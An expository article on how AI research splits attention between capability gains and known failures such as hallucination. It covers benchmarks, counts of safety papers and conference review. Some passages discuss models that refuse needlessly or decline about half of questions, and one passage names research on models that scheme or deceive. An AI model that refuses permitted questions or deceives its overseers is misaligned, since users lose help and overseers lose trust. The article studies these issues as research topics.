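# How AI research divides its attention between new capabilities and known failures

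## What capability research and work on failures are

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) includes two broad kinds of work. *Capability research* aims to make AI systems do more, or do what they already do better, faster or more cheaply. Work on failures starts from known faults in existing systems. Researchers measure a fault, look for its cause, try to fix it, or work out how to warn people who may encounter it. Both kinds need money, computing power, staff time and space in publications, all of which are limited. A question's *research attention* is the amount of these resources it receives.

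The fault researchers call *hallucination* shows the difference well. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Sometimes it hallucinates, stating something false in the same assured tone as something true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave an invented title and the wrong year.

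This is a *failure mode*, a known, repeatable way in which an AI system goes wrong. A single wrong date might be a fluke, but wrong dates on every attempt, and wrong titles from three companies' models, point to something in how people build these systems. A *limitation* is broader. It is a stated boundary on what a system can do or on what a study shows. For example, a model has a limitation if it has no information about events after its training ended, and a failure mode if it makes up an event from the following month.

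### One failure, five kinds of work

Before anyone can say whether invented answers are becoming rarer, someone has to count them. The usual tool is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built one for this fault at the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. The model under test has no web search, and its instructions are to answer only if confident. A second AI model grades each answer as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The counts yield three figures:

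- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model got right, so it is easy to misread. In November 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, which means it gave false answers to about half of all the questions (81% of the remaining 61%). Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model could rank high on the index by declining every question. It would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

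Explaining the failure is a different job. Kalai and colleagues do it with mathematics. Their argument concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns the statistics of its text, and it compares writing a true statement with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can do the easier task after a fashion: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Test that method on an even mixture of true statements and random errors, and its mistakes set a floor under the model's own:

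error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to false ones, which is tiny for a birthday (one right date against 364 wrong ones), and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is usually small after this stage. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can tell true from false only by memory. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. Later training fails to remove the habit mostly because scoring rules reward guessing, according to Kalai and colleagues.

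Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the cause inside the model instead. Before a model writes its first word, it assigns a score to every word that could come next. They took the highest score among words that open an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that open an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure". A positive difference means the model is about to answer, and this matched its behaviour 97.6% of the time. Across ten models and three sets of questions, the difference was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. It still tended to be lower for those questions than for answerable ones, so the model carried some signal that it should decline. The group traced the decision to typically about 5% of the model's components. Those in earlier layers push towards an answer, and those in later layers push against it, often too weakly.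 All ten models were small by current standards, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently.

As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small add-on in the same paper that reads those components and decides whether the model should answer. Its decisions were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the model's own scores, and it cut needless refusals by a factor of 2.5. Kalai and colleagues list an older remedy, training on human ratings of answers, among the methods that reduce hallucination. But *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a tool for recording how reliable people find a model, lists the same training among the sources of the problem, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

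Declining to answer can reduce hallucinations, but it also makes a model less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave accurate descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama declined more often and had a hallucination rate of 30%, compared with Gemma's 58.7%. Three other models declined about half of the questions or more, and few people would keep using an assistant that did so.

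People can warn users about a failure even if nobody can remove it. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a 2024 proof by Xu and others that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, and concludes that the practical aim would then be "management and disclosure". The proof doesn't rule out reducing errors. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be useless. *KGHaluBench* suggests that a model that declines to answer should also guide the user to a reliable source.

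The remaining route is to train a stronger model without working on the failure itself. The model retains more facts, so it has fewer gaps to fill with invented ones. Sometimes this does little to reduce hallucination. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro covered more facts than the models before it but kept its predecessor's 88% hallucination rate. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. But when it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one 72.6% of the time, up from 63.6%. The share of all questions with a false answer therefore rose slightly, from about 22% to about 24%.

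Over a longer period, false answers have clearly become less common. On the revised question set of October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which means it gave false answers to about 12% of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader a year earlier, had given false answers to about 31%, on a set that was if anything easier. But the hallucination rate did not fall. It was 48% for the older model, and the newer model's scores imply a rate somewhat above half. Fable 5.2 gives fewer false answers mainly because it gets more questions right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, while its Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of only 4% on the revised set. More knowledge alone can hardly explain a drop that large, though the scores don't show what Google changed.

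### Which of this is safety research

*Safety research* is work meant to reduce harm from AI systems. Training Fable 5.2 was capability research by this definition, even though it made false answers rarer, and a study of why models invent birthdays can be safety research even if it doesn't change any model. The definition depends on the purpose of the work, which is hard to determine from a finished paper.

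*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* both explains and reduces a failure mode, so a count of papers by type of work could put it under either heading. It could also count as capability research, because a model that answers when it can and declines when it should is a better product, and companies would pay for it. The part of safety research that also makes systems more capable is called *spillover*, and there seems to be a lot of it. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models on common safety benchmarks and found that scores on many of the benchmarks rise closely with general capability. A benchmark that mostly tracks capability cannot detect improvement that favours safety over a system's other qualities, which the paper calls "differential safety progress".

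Definitions of safety also differ. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines a system as safe if it avoids causing unintended harm, and classes deliberate attacks under security. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of AI scientists, defines a safe system as one that is "trustworthy, reliable, and secure". An invented fact, such as a wrong birthday, is a safety failure under the second definition because it makes the system less reliable, but under the first only if it causes harm.

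Capability researchers have to show that a system can do something, while safety researchers often have to show that nobody can make it do something, which is much harder. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. A hospital choosing a model would want to know which 12% of questions Fable 5.2 got wrong, and an average score doesn't show that. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes, however, that safety researchers spend much of their time evaluating what systems can do, including dangerous things. From outside, that work can look a lot like capability measurement.

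### Who divides the attention

No single person or body decides how much attention goes to failures. Researchers choose their own topics, within what their employer and equipment allow. Most AI research appears at large annual conferences. In *conference review*, a few other researchers read and score each submitted paper, and the organisers consider those scores when deciding whether to accept it. Reviewers therefore influence what counts as a success, and careers depend on such successes.

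Company managers control more. A *frontier company*, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains the most capable AI models. Its managers assign staff, decide what to publish and when to release a model, and allocate *compute*, the computing power needed to train, study and run AI models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes capability research, safety research and paying customers as competing for the same chips. Its reference case assumes that they get 50%, 5% and 45% of the compute, respectively. Safety research then gets 5% of all compute but about 9% of the compute for research, so a *safety share*, the fraction of some total that goes to safety research, is meaningless unless one names the total.

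Public funders, such as research councils and ministries, can attach conditions to the taxpayers' money they control, while foundations can use private money to fund work that has no buyer. Neither usually has compute on the scale of a frontier company, so their choices most affect work that doesn't need that much.

### The order in which technologies arrive

One argument that the division matters, even if stronger models may end up failing less anyway, predates current AI systems. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. He argued that when a technology has large commercial value and many independent powers can build it, someone will break a ban, and for something like a self-replicating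 nanobot a single violation could be fatal. People do have some power over how fast technologies come and in what order, so defences against nanotechnology should arrive before the weapons, and vaccines and sensors before new biological agents.

Bostrom later warned about AI, but in 2002 he put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to promote, because it could help with the other risks and people would have to face its own dangers sooner or later. The principle by itself does not settle whether capability research should go faster or slower. *Against racing to AGI* argues for slower, because doubling the speed of development would halve the time researchers have to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next replaces it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* accepts that slower progress gives safety knowledge time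 to build up, but adds that people also live longer with whatever risk the current systems carry and wait longer for the benefits.

Spillover complicates Bostrom's proposal. He treated advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral, at least in most hands. If much safety research also makes systems more capable, shifting money towards it changes the order in which technologies arrive by less than one would expect from the amount moved.

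### Trust and reliance

Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations undermine trust. Testing such a claim requires distinguishing trust from reliance. John Lee and Katrina See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. Someone with a deadline may copy a chatbot's answer even though they tell a survey that chatbots are unreliable.

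People can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See recall the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also describe paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. *Calibrated trust* matches a system's reliability, an idea that *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces to work by Muir in 1987. It also has to vary with the question. A user might accept a language model's account of a famous battle but look up a stranger's birthday elsewhere.

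A fall in trust after news of a failure can be an improvement if people had trusted the system more than it deserved. Trust can also fall too far, so that people stop using the system for things it does well. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with surveys that measure only how much people trust AI.

Two questions remain. What determines how research divides its attention between new capabilities and known failures, when so many people influence it? And how does that division affect the trust of users, software developers and the public, and does a loss of trust change the division in turn?

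## How much published research is about failures

Publications are the easiest form of research attention to count from outside, since most are public. Three recent counts put the share of AI papers that deal with safety or failures at about 2%, 8.3% and more than 30%, so people can quote a figure for or against the claim that researchers neglect failures. All three counts can be right, because they cover different papers and years and use different definitions.

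### Three counts

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University has published the broadest counts. Its report *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 articles on AI safety released between 2018 and 2023. Safety research grew by 312% over that period, but AI research as a whole also grew, and safety made up only about 2% of it. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, also 2% of AI research.

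There were too many articles for people to read, so ETO trained a program to classify them. Analysts first labeled each article in a sample as safety research or not. ETO then tested simple rules, such as keyword matches, and kept those with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that at least 74 of every 100 articles a rule picked out were about safety. It trained the final classifier on the labels these rules produced.

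ETO's tables now run to 2024. They don't include a world total, but their percentages imply one. The 11,829 safety articles with an American author make up 21% of ETO's safety articles, which implies about 56,000 in all. The 459,932 AI articles with a Chinese author make up 25% of ETO's AI articles, which implies about 1.84 million. Safety articles were therefore about 3% of AI articles from 2019 to 2024. Some of the rise from 2% may come from rounding, or from the changes to the underlying database that ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes. Some of it is probably real, since safety articles grew faster than AI articles in all nine countries that appear in both sets of tables.

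The figure of 8.3% comes from a much smaller and more selective set of papers, those accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. These are the leading machine-learning conferences, and they accept between 20% and 30% of submissions. A project released in 2026 used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers they had accepted since 2019, based on titles and abstracts. There were four classes: safety (mainly of advanced systems), truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. Safety's share was 0.3% in 2019, 1.0% in 2022, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. In 2026 it reached 8.3%, or 999 of 11,979 papers, not counting NeurIPS, which meets at the end of the year.

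A separate count gives similar results. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including some on language processing and on AI ethics, and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, compared with 0.7% and 6.1% for the three conferences. This agreement makes it less likely that the growth is a quirk of one classifier. It doesn't show that the definition of safety is right, because both projects defined it in much the same way. Silva, too, reserved "safety" for work on highly capable systems and had a separate class for reliability.

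The highest figure is for papers about the limitations of language models, a wider category than safety. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 30% of papers on language models counted as limitation papers by early 2025, up from about 10% in early 2022. Kostikova and colleagues collected nearly 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025. Most came from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review, and the rest from leading conferences, mainly on language processing. They kept the 64,110 papers that contained at least one of 90 keywords linked to language models. A language model then rated each abstract from 0 to 5 for how much it discussed the limitations of such models.

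A paper needed a rating of 3 to count, which means it discussed one or two limitations "in moderate detail but not as the primary focus". To check the language model's ratings, four people applied the same scale to 445 abstracts. Their most common rating was 2, given to 169 papers that mention a limitation only briefly, for instance to justify a new method. Only 9 papers were entirely about limitations. The model agreed with the human ratings about as well as people agreed with each other (0.74 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). When it was wrong, it tended to rate papers too high.

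The choice of 3 matters a great deal. The full set of ratings allows one to recalculate the share with other cut-offs, for the whole period:

| Lowest rating that counts | Share of language-model papers | Share of all papers collected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (brief mention) | 76% | 16% |
| 3 (moderate detail) | 28% | 6% |
| 4 (a major focus) | 14% | 3% |
| 5 (the entire subject) | 1% | 0.2% |

### Why the shares differ

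Much of the gap between 30% and the other figures exists because they are shares of different totals. Kostikova and colleagues divide by papers on language models, which made up only about 30% of the arXiv papers they collected from early 2025. Limitation papers were therefore about 9% of those arXiv papers (30% of 30%). ETO's total is broader still. It includes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, about a tenth of all AI research, and many of these are about reading scans or predicting diseases rather than how AI systems behave.

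The 2% and 8.3% figures differ mainly because they cover different years. ETO's 2% is an average over the six years ending in 2023, while the conferences' 8.3% is for 2026 alone. From 2019 to 2024, the three conferences accepted 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%. ETO's share for the same years is higher, at about 3%, as one would expect given the narrower definition used for the conference figure.

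ETO counts work that helps AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". This definition includes research on resistance to unusual or hostile inputs, methods for explaining a system's decisions, unwanted bias, and even user training. It excludes work that only makes systems more accurate.

The definitions classify some papers differently. ETO and Kostikova and colleagues would probably both count a paper on why language models invent birthdays. In the conference count it would more likely fall under truthfulness, so the 8.3% leaves out much of the research on hallucination. A study of stickers that make a camera mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign would count for ETO, but not for Kostikova and colleagues, because it involves no language model. A paper that describes how badly models handle long chains of reasoning and then presents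 a better training method could easily earn a 3 for its discussion of limitations, although its purpose is to make models more capable.

Papers of that last kind may be common, since reasoning is among the limitations that researchers study most. The 30% therefore measures how many papers discuss what language models do badly, for whatever purpose, and is a poor estimate of the safety share. The 14% in the table is the share of papers that make limitations a major focus, but even that includes limitations such as high computing costs, which few people would call a safety problem.

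The definition of safety also affects how fast the field appears to grow. *Brainrot* (2026) applied a wider definition to generative AI papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences. It put the share of those papers about safety at about 9% in 2022 and about 12% in 2025, an increase of a third. In the narrower conference count, the share grew sixfold over the same years.

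The count also depends on whether it includes ethics papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by their vocabulary and found that 44.6% used only safety terms, 45.9% used only ethics terms, and the rest used both. Adding ethics to a count of safety papers would therefore roughly double it. In Silva's data, ethics papers made up between 5% and 7% of the total. It seems reasonable to regard discrimination by an AI system as a failure. If ethics papers are included on that basis, the combined share doubled from about 6% in 2020 to about 12% in 2025, while the safety share alone grew about thirteenfold.

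### Which failures get the most study

Four subfields account for 73% of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count:

- *Interpretability* (657 papers) tries to work out what happens inside a model.
- *Alignment training* (457) tries to make models follow people's intentions and values.
- *Adversarial robustness* (298) deals with inputs that someone has designed to make a system fail.
- *Red-teaming* (286) means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

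Other subfields are much smaller. There are 34 papers about scheming and deception by models. Nine are about *control*, the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its users. Five are about *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to have a fault so they can study it.

Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield in the conference count from 2020 to 2022, until interpretability overtook it in 2023. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used citations to group papers and found 15,197 papers in eight groups related to safety. The largest group, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost entirely with *adversarial examples*, such as a photograph of a school bus with changes too small for people to notice, which a program labels an ostrich with high confidence.

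Most of these subfields are methods, though, and a paper on interpretability may concern any failure or none. Kostikova and colleagues sorted their papers by limitation, using two techniques. In the conference papers, reasoning was the most common limitation with both techniques, at 36% of limitation papers with one and 26% with the other. On arXiv the ranking depended on the technique. When each paper could have only one topic, social bias (17%) and security risks (16%) were more common than reasoning (11%). When papers could have several topics, a broad category called trustworthiness was the most common at 21%, followed by reasoning at 13% and *generalisation*, or coping with unfamiliar material, at 10%.

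Researchers have also shifted which failures they write about. On arXiv, the share of language-model papers that discuss hallucination more than tripled in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Among limitation papers, the shares on alignment problems and security risks grew between 2022 and early 2025, while generalisation fell from around 35% to 20% and bias from a peak near 25% to about 13%. The total number of limitation papers was growing, so a falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers. Kostikova and colleagues point out that the figures measure how much people write about a problem, not how severe it is.

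Some harms hardly appear in the research. At the main technical conferences, *Brainrot* found no papers on *deskilling*, the loss of skills that people hand over to AI, and only two on addiction. Of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none make it central. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva attributes this partly to ideology, arguing that the safety community decides whose harm counts as a catastrophe and leaves racism out. There may also be a practical reason, since 94% of the safety papers rely on automated measurements. A researcher can test a model for hallucinations in an afternoon, but finding out whether it makes people worse at their jobs takes months and willing participants.

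### Do researchers neglect failures?

Researchers cite AI safety articles more than AI articles overall, which suggests that they take an interest in failures. In ETO's data for 2018 to 2023, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16.

Safety articles are cited more partly because American researchers, whose work attracts more citations in general, write a larger share of them than of AI articles overall. But safety articles also averaged more citations within each of the nine countries for which ETO's tables allow the comparison. For 2019 to 2024, safety articles with an American author averaged 48.1 citations, compared with 33.9 for all AI articles with an American author. The figures were 35.5 and 22.3 for China, and 37.8 and 34.2 for the United Kingdom, where the gap was much smaller.

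A few famous papers might also pull up the average. ETO separately lists the most-cited 10% of articles in each field each year. Among safety articles with an American author, 14% are in that group, and they received about 68% of the citations. Without them, the average falls from 48 citations per article to about 18. The equivalent average for all AI articles with an American author is about 10.5, so the less famous safety articles also get more citations than their counterparts across AI.

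This is decent evidence that researchers don't ignore work on failures, but weaker evidence about whether enough of them do it. An author who mentions hallucination in one sentence to justify a new method needs something to cite, and the 169 abstracts rated 2 suggest that such sentences are common. If few people studied a problem that many others kept running into, the result would also be a small number of papers with many citations each.

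Most recent safety papers have no tie to organisations or funders dedicated to safety, which suggests that interest in failures extends beyond a small group of specialists. The conference project compared each paper's affiliations and acknowledgements with a list of such bodies, which also included the large AI companies. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to a body on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text was available had one, or 16%. Papers without such ties account for about 85% of the growth in the number of safety papers between those years. The project estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations, which would hardly change the result.

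Philanthropy still matters for the minority that have ties. Across all years, 120 papers credit the foundation Open Philanthropy, while no other philanthropic funder is credited in more than about ten. But the specialists now produce a small part of the total, and most authors apparently came to the subject by other routes, which is evidence against a general lack of interest.

Some of the growth may come from relabelling. The classifier is given only the title and abstract, so an author's papers could start being counted when the author replaces the word "robustness" with "safety", even if the subject stays the same. Growth is much slower under *Brainrot*'s wider definition, which fits this explanation but also fits a real move from older topics to newer ones. Telling these apart would require comparing the same authors' papers over time.

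Absolute numbers give the claim of neglect more support. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 a year to 744, while the number of other papers rose from 2,692 to 11,505. The conferences added twelve other papers for each additional safety paper. This ratio is falling, and between 2024 and 2025 it was about eight to one. The other papers include those classed under truthfulness or ethics, so not all of them are capability research.

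These figures don't show what the right share would be, because that depends on how much damage the failures do and how much another paper would help. The claim that researchers neglect failures is much easier to defend for particular subjects, such as deskilling or control, than for failures as a whole.

### What paper counts miss

Much research never becomes public, which affects every figure here. According to ETO's *Documentation*, there is no way to know how much military and commercial work is missing, or how including it would change the results. If companies are more willing to publish their safety research than the methods behind their best products, published papers overstate safety's share of the work.

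ETO also leaves out articles without an English title or abstract. In its data, safety makes up about 4.5% of AI articles with an American author and 1.5% of those with a Chinese author. Most of Chinese researchers' work in Chinese is missing from both the safety and overall AI counts, so the lower share doesn't establish that they care less about safety.

Conference counts miss work that authors never submitted or reviewers rejected, and this gap is large for safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted solely to AI safety and that the newest work often appears as preprints and blog posts. Of the 1,780 safety papers they collected, only 383 came from an existing, mostly peer-reviewed set. The other 1,397 came from the output of 35 research groups and a number of individuals. The collection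 still leaves out blog posts, which rarely include the information needed for the analysis. The nine conference papers on control are therefore a poor measure of how many people work on it.

A classifier's mistakes matter more when the topic it is looking for is rare. Suppose that 2% of articles are about safety, and that a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly includes 1% of the rest. It would report a share of about 3%, which is 1.5 times the true figure. ETO acknowledges that its classifier produces some false positives and describes its numbers as estimates.

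All of these projects also relied entirely or almost entirely on titles and abstracts. A paper that introduces a stronger model may therefore count as pure capability research even if it spends several pages, including its Limitations section, on the model's failures. A paper about a slightly better search tool can also count as research on failures because its abstract opens with a warning about hallucination.

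The largest omission from a count of papers is the size of each project. A paper that took a student a month counts the same as one that took fifty engineers a year and thousands of chips. Capability projects probably tend to be larger, given the cost of training a leading model, so safety's share of money and compute could be well below its share of papers.

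## How conference review treats gains, failures and stated limitations

Counts of accepted papers leave out work that authors abandoned or reviewers turned down. Information about failure can be lost at each step, from the experiment to the conference's decision. Suppose a doctoral student designs a training method that should make a language model invent fewer facts. If it does no better than existing methods, the student will probably move on without writing it up. If it does better, the student writes a paper, puts the improvement in the abstract, and decides how much to say about the cases where the method made results worse. Reviewers then score the paper, and the organisers accept or reject it.

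Acceptance also depends partly on luck. In 2021, NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same 882 submissions. According to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Authors who can't predict the decision have good reason to lead with whatever reviewers are most likely to value.

### What authors put forward

Complaints about how AI research treats failures date back to at least the 1970s. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) called for carefully documented failures and ridiculed several bad habits, all of which McDermott admitted to sharing. One was identifying the shortcomings of version I of a program and then behaving as though version II already existed. In a 2009 summary of the essay, Jocelyn Ireson-Paine noted that this habit inhibits further research, and believed that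 it still happened. Presumably other people see little point in working on a problem that someone appears to have dealt with. McDermott expected other fields to have equally bad faults.

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) measured what researchers praise in their own work in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They took the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and read the main sections of each paper sentence by sentence, noting every quality it presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96 papers, generalisation in 89, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. Only two papers mentioned that the work might have harmful effects, and only one of those discussed them.

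The 98 papers that did not mention harm may still have described their technical faults openly. Birhane and colleagues were looking for negative effects on society, and a paper can explain at length where its method fails without discussing those. Their sample also includes only papers that were accepted and then highly cited. They chose it because authors write submissions to persuade reviewers, so successful papers should show what authors think reviewers want. That seems a fair inference about authors, but showing that reviewers actually prefer such papers would also require reading the rejected ones.

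*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, using word lists to detect ten values. Abstracts in AI fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Those in older fields such as operating systems stressed efficiency and performance, so the emphasis on gains extends beyond AI. Over the decade, seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts, so authors were promoting their work more openly in general.

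Jiang and colleagues drew up their list of ten values after reading 100 abstracts from across computer science. The list includes fairness, privacy and understanding a phenomenon, but not showing that something doesn't work. Their data end in 2022, before much of the growth in papers about the limitations of language models.

### Two kinds of negative result

A *negative result* is a finding that a new method is no better than existing ones, or that an accepted method does worse than people believed. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), who call for more of both kinds in *Position*, define the term using a *null hypothesis*, the default assumption that an experiment tries to overturn. They write that in machine learning this is usually the assumption that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on the relevant problems. A result is positive if it overturns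 that assumption and negative otherwise.

The student whose training method made no difference has a negative result about a new method. A finding that a popular method for reducing invented facts fails on questions about little-known people would be a negative result about an existing method. This second group includes failed attempts to reproduce published findings and studies of failure modes.

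Some negative results about existing methods have been very influential. In 1994 Bengio and colleagues analysed why recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, have trouble learning connections between distant steps. The signal that corrects the network during training fades as it passes back through the sequence. Three years later Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory, a design that targets this weakness. Adversarial examples, such as a picture of a school bus that a program classifies as an ostrich, also began as a fault in an accepted method, and a research community formed to study them.

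Karl and colleagues believe that papers exposing a flaw in an accepted method are better regarded than papers whose new method fails to win, and that conferences publish them more often. They give no figures for this, though the growth in papers about failures is consistent with it. There are good reasons to expect a difference. A fault in an accepted method affects the many people who rely on it, whereas nobody relies on a new method that lost. A fault is also easier to establish, because one reproducible example is enough, but a new method may lose because of a programming error or badly chosen settings, which a reviewer can't easily detect.

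Karl and colleagues reply that the same doubts apply to wins, since a small gain may come from lucky settings or a favourable choice of test data. Their argument could go further, because researchers usually look for a mistake when their method loses but have less reason to when it wins. Mistakes that make a method look better may therefore be more likely to survive.

Another objection is that negative results would lower the quality of published research. Karl and colleagues concede that papers with performance gains probably have more impact on average than papers without them, and they don't want negative results to make up most of the literature. They want reviewers to ask whether the failure is surprising and how well the authors explain it. They also acknowledge a personal interest, because reviewers had rejected some of their own papers for lacking competitive results.

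Review guidelines list significance, relevance and novelty as criteria, but Karl and colleagues argue that in practice reviewers rely on a performance figure instead because it is much easier to assess. That figure can be a poor substitute. They cite a review of machine-learning models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course, which identified 2,212 relevant studies, examined the 62 that passed quality screening, and found that none of the models was of any clinical use.

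### A literature made only of wins

*Publication bias* is the distortion that arises when positive results are published more readily than negative ones. It can be large even if every researcher is honest. Suppose, for example, that researchers develop 100 new methods, of which 10 are better than existing ones. Their tests detect 80% of the real improvements and wrongly pass 5% of the methods that are no better.

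| | Test shows a win | Test shows no win | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly better | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No better | 4.5 | 85.5 | 90 |
| All methods | 12.5 | 87.5 | 100 |

If conferences publish only positive results, readers see 12.5 reported improvements, of which 4.5 (36%) are false. They don't see the other 87.5 results, nearly all of which are correct. The share of false improvements is much higher than the test's 5% error rate because methods that don't work outnumber those that do by nine to one.

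The 36% depends heavily on how many of the 100 methods are truly better. If 30 were, there would be 24 real wins and 3.5 false ones, so only 13% of the wins would be false. The share of false wins is therefore highest for speculative ideas, most of which fail.

The problem also gets worse if researchers try several versions of a test and report the best one. With five independent tries, a method that is no better has a 23% chance of at least one false win (1 − 0.95⁵). The 90 methods that are no better then produce about 20 false wins, compared with about 10 real ones, so about two-thirds of the published wins are false. Actual tries usually share data and code, so they are not fully independent and the effect would be smaller. Still, Karl and colleagues cite an analysis of public machine-learning competitions that found several cases where the winner's lead was smaller than the random variation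 in the scores.

If the 87.5 unseen results were published, readers would know that there had been 100 attempts, of which they should expect four or five to succeed by luck. Any false wins would still be false, but other teams could avoid repeating failed attempts. If three teams independently test the same useless method, there is a 14% chance that at least one gets a false win, and that team's paper is the one that appears.

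Retesting published wins would help more directly. If another team retested all 12.5, about 6.4 of the 8 real improvements would pass again, but only about 0.2 of the 4.5 false ones would, so about 3% of the methods that passed twice would be false improvements. The retests would also produce about six negative results, most of them correct. Karl and colleagues say that researchers rarely do such work because proposing yet another method gives them a much better chance of publication.

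Some workshops already publish negative results, including *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!* at NeurIPS and a similar one for language processing research. Karl and colleagues also suggest splitting review into two stages. Reviewers would first judge the idea and the experimental design without seeing the results, then check the finished paper for soundness. In the example, the first decision on each of the 100 methods would then not depend on whether it won.

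NeurIPS took a smaller step for its 2026 conference. It asked authors to choose a type for their paper, and one option was "Negative Results", for papers whose main contribution is "in understanding a negative result" (NeurIPS, 2026). That wording seems to mean that authors should explain a failure as well as report it, much as Karl and colleagues recommend. Explaining a failure makes for a better paper, but it takes work, and a student with a new idea to try may not think it worth the time, so most of the 87.5 would probably still go unwritten.

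### Compulsory Limitations sections

Conferences have tried another remedy on a much larger scale by requiring authors to disclose weaknesses in the papers they publish. This could stop authors from leaving out failures when they write up a success, though it does nothing for projects they abandoned.

Two leading conferences on language processing require accepted papers to include a Limitations section, EMNLP since 2022 and ACL since 2023. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system that such conferences share, doesn't count the section toward its page limits, which are eight pages for a long paper and four for a short one, so authors don't have to cut an experiment to make room for it.

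Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, analysed 16,067 limitations sections from 2020 to 2025. Before the rule, fewer than 10% of papers had one. At the first conference with the rule, 97.8% did, and by EMNLP 2025 every paper did. The rule almost certainly caused this jump, which came as soon as it took effect. For comparison, Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues (2025), in *BAGELS*, cite a finding that 27% of biomedical papers didn't discuss limitations.

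It is harder to tell how much the sections disclose. Their median length after the rule was about 140 to 150 words, slightly less than before, but the average number of different kinds of limitation they covered rose from 1.6 at ACL 2020 to 3.0 at EMNLP 2025.

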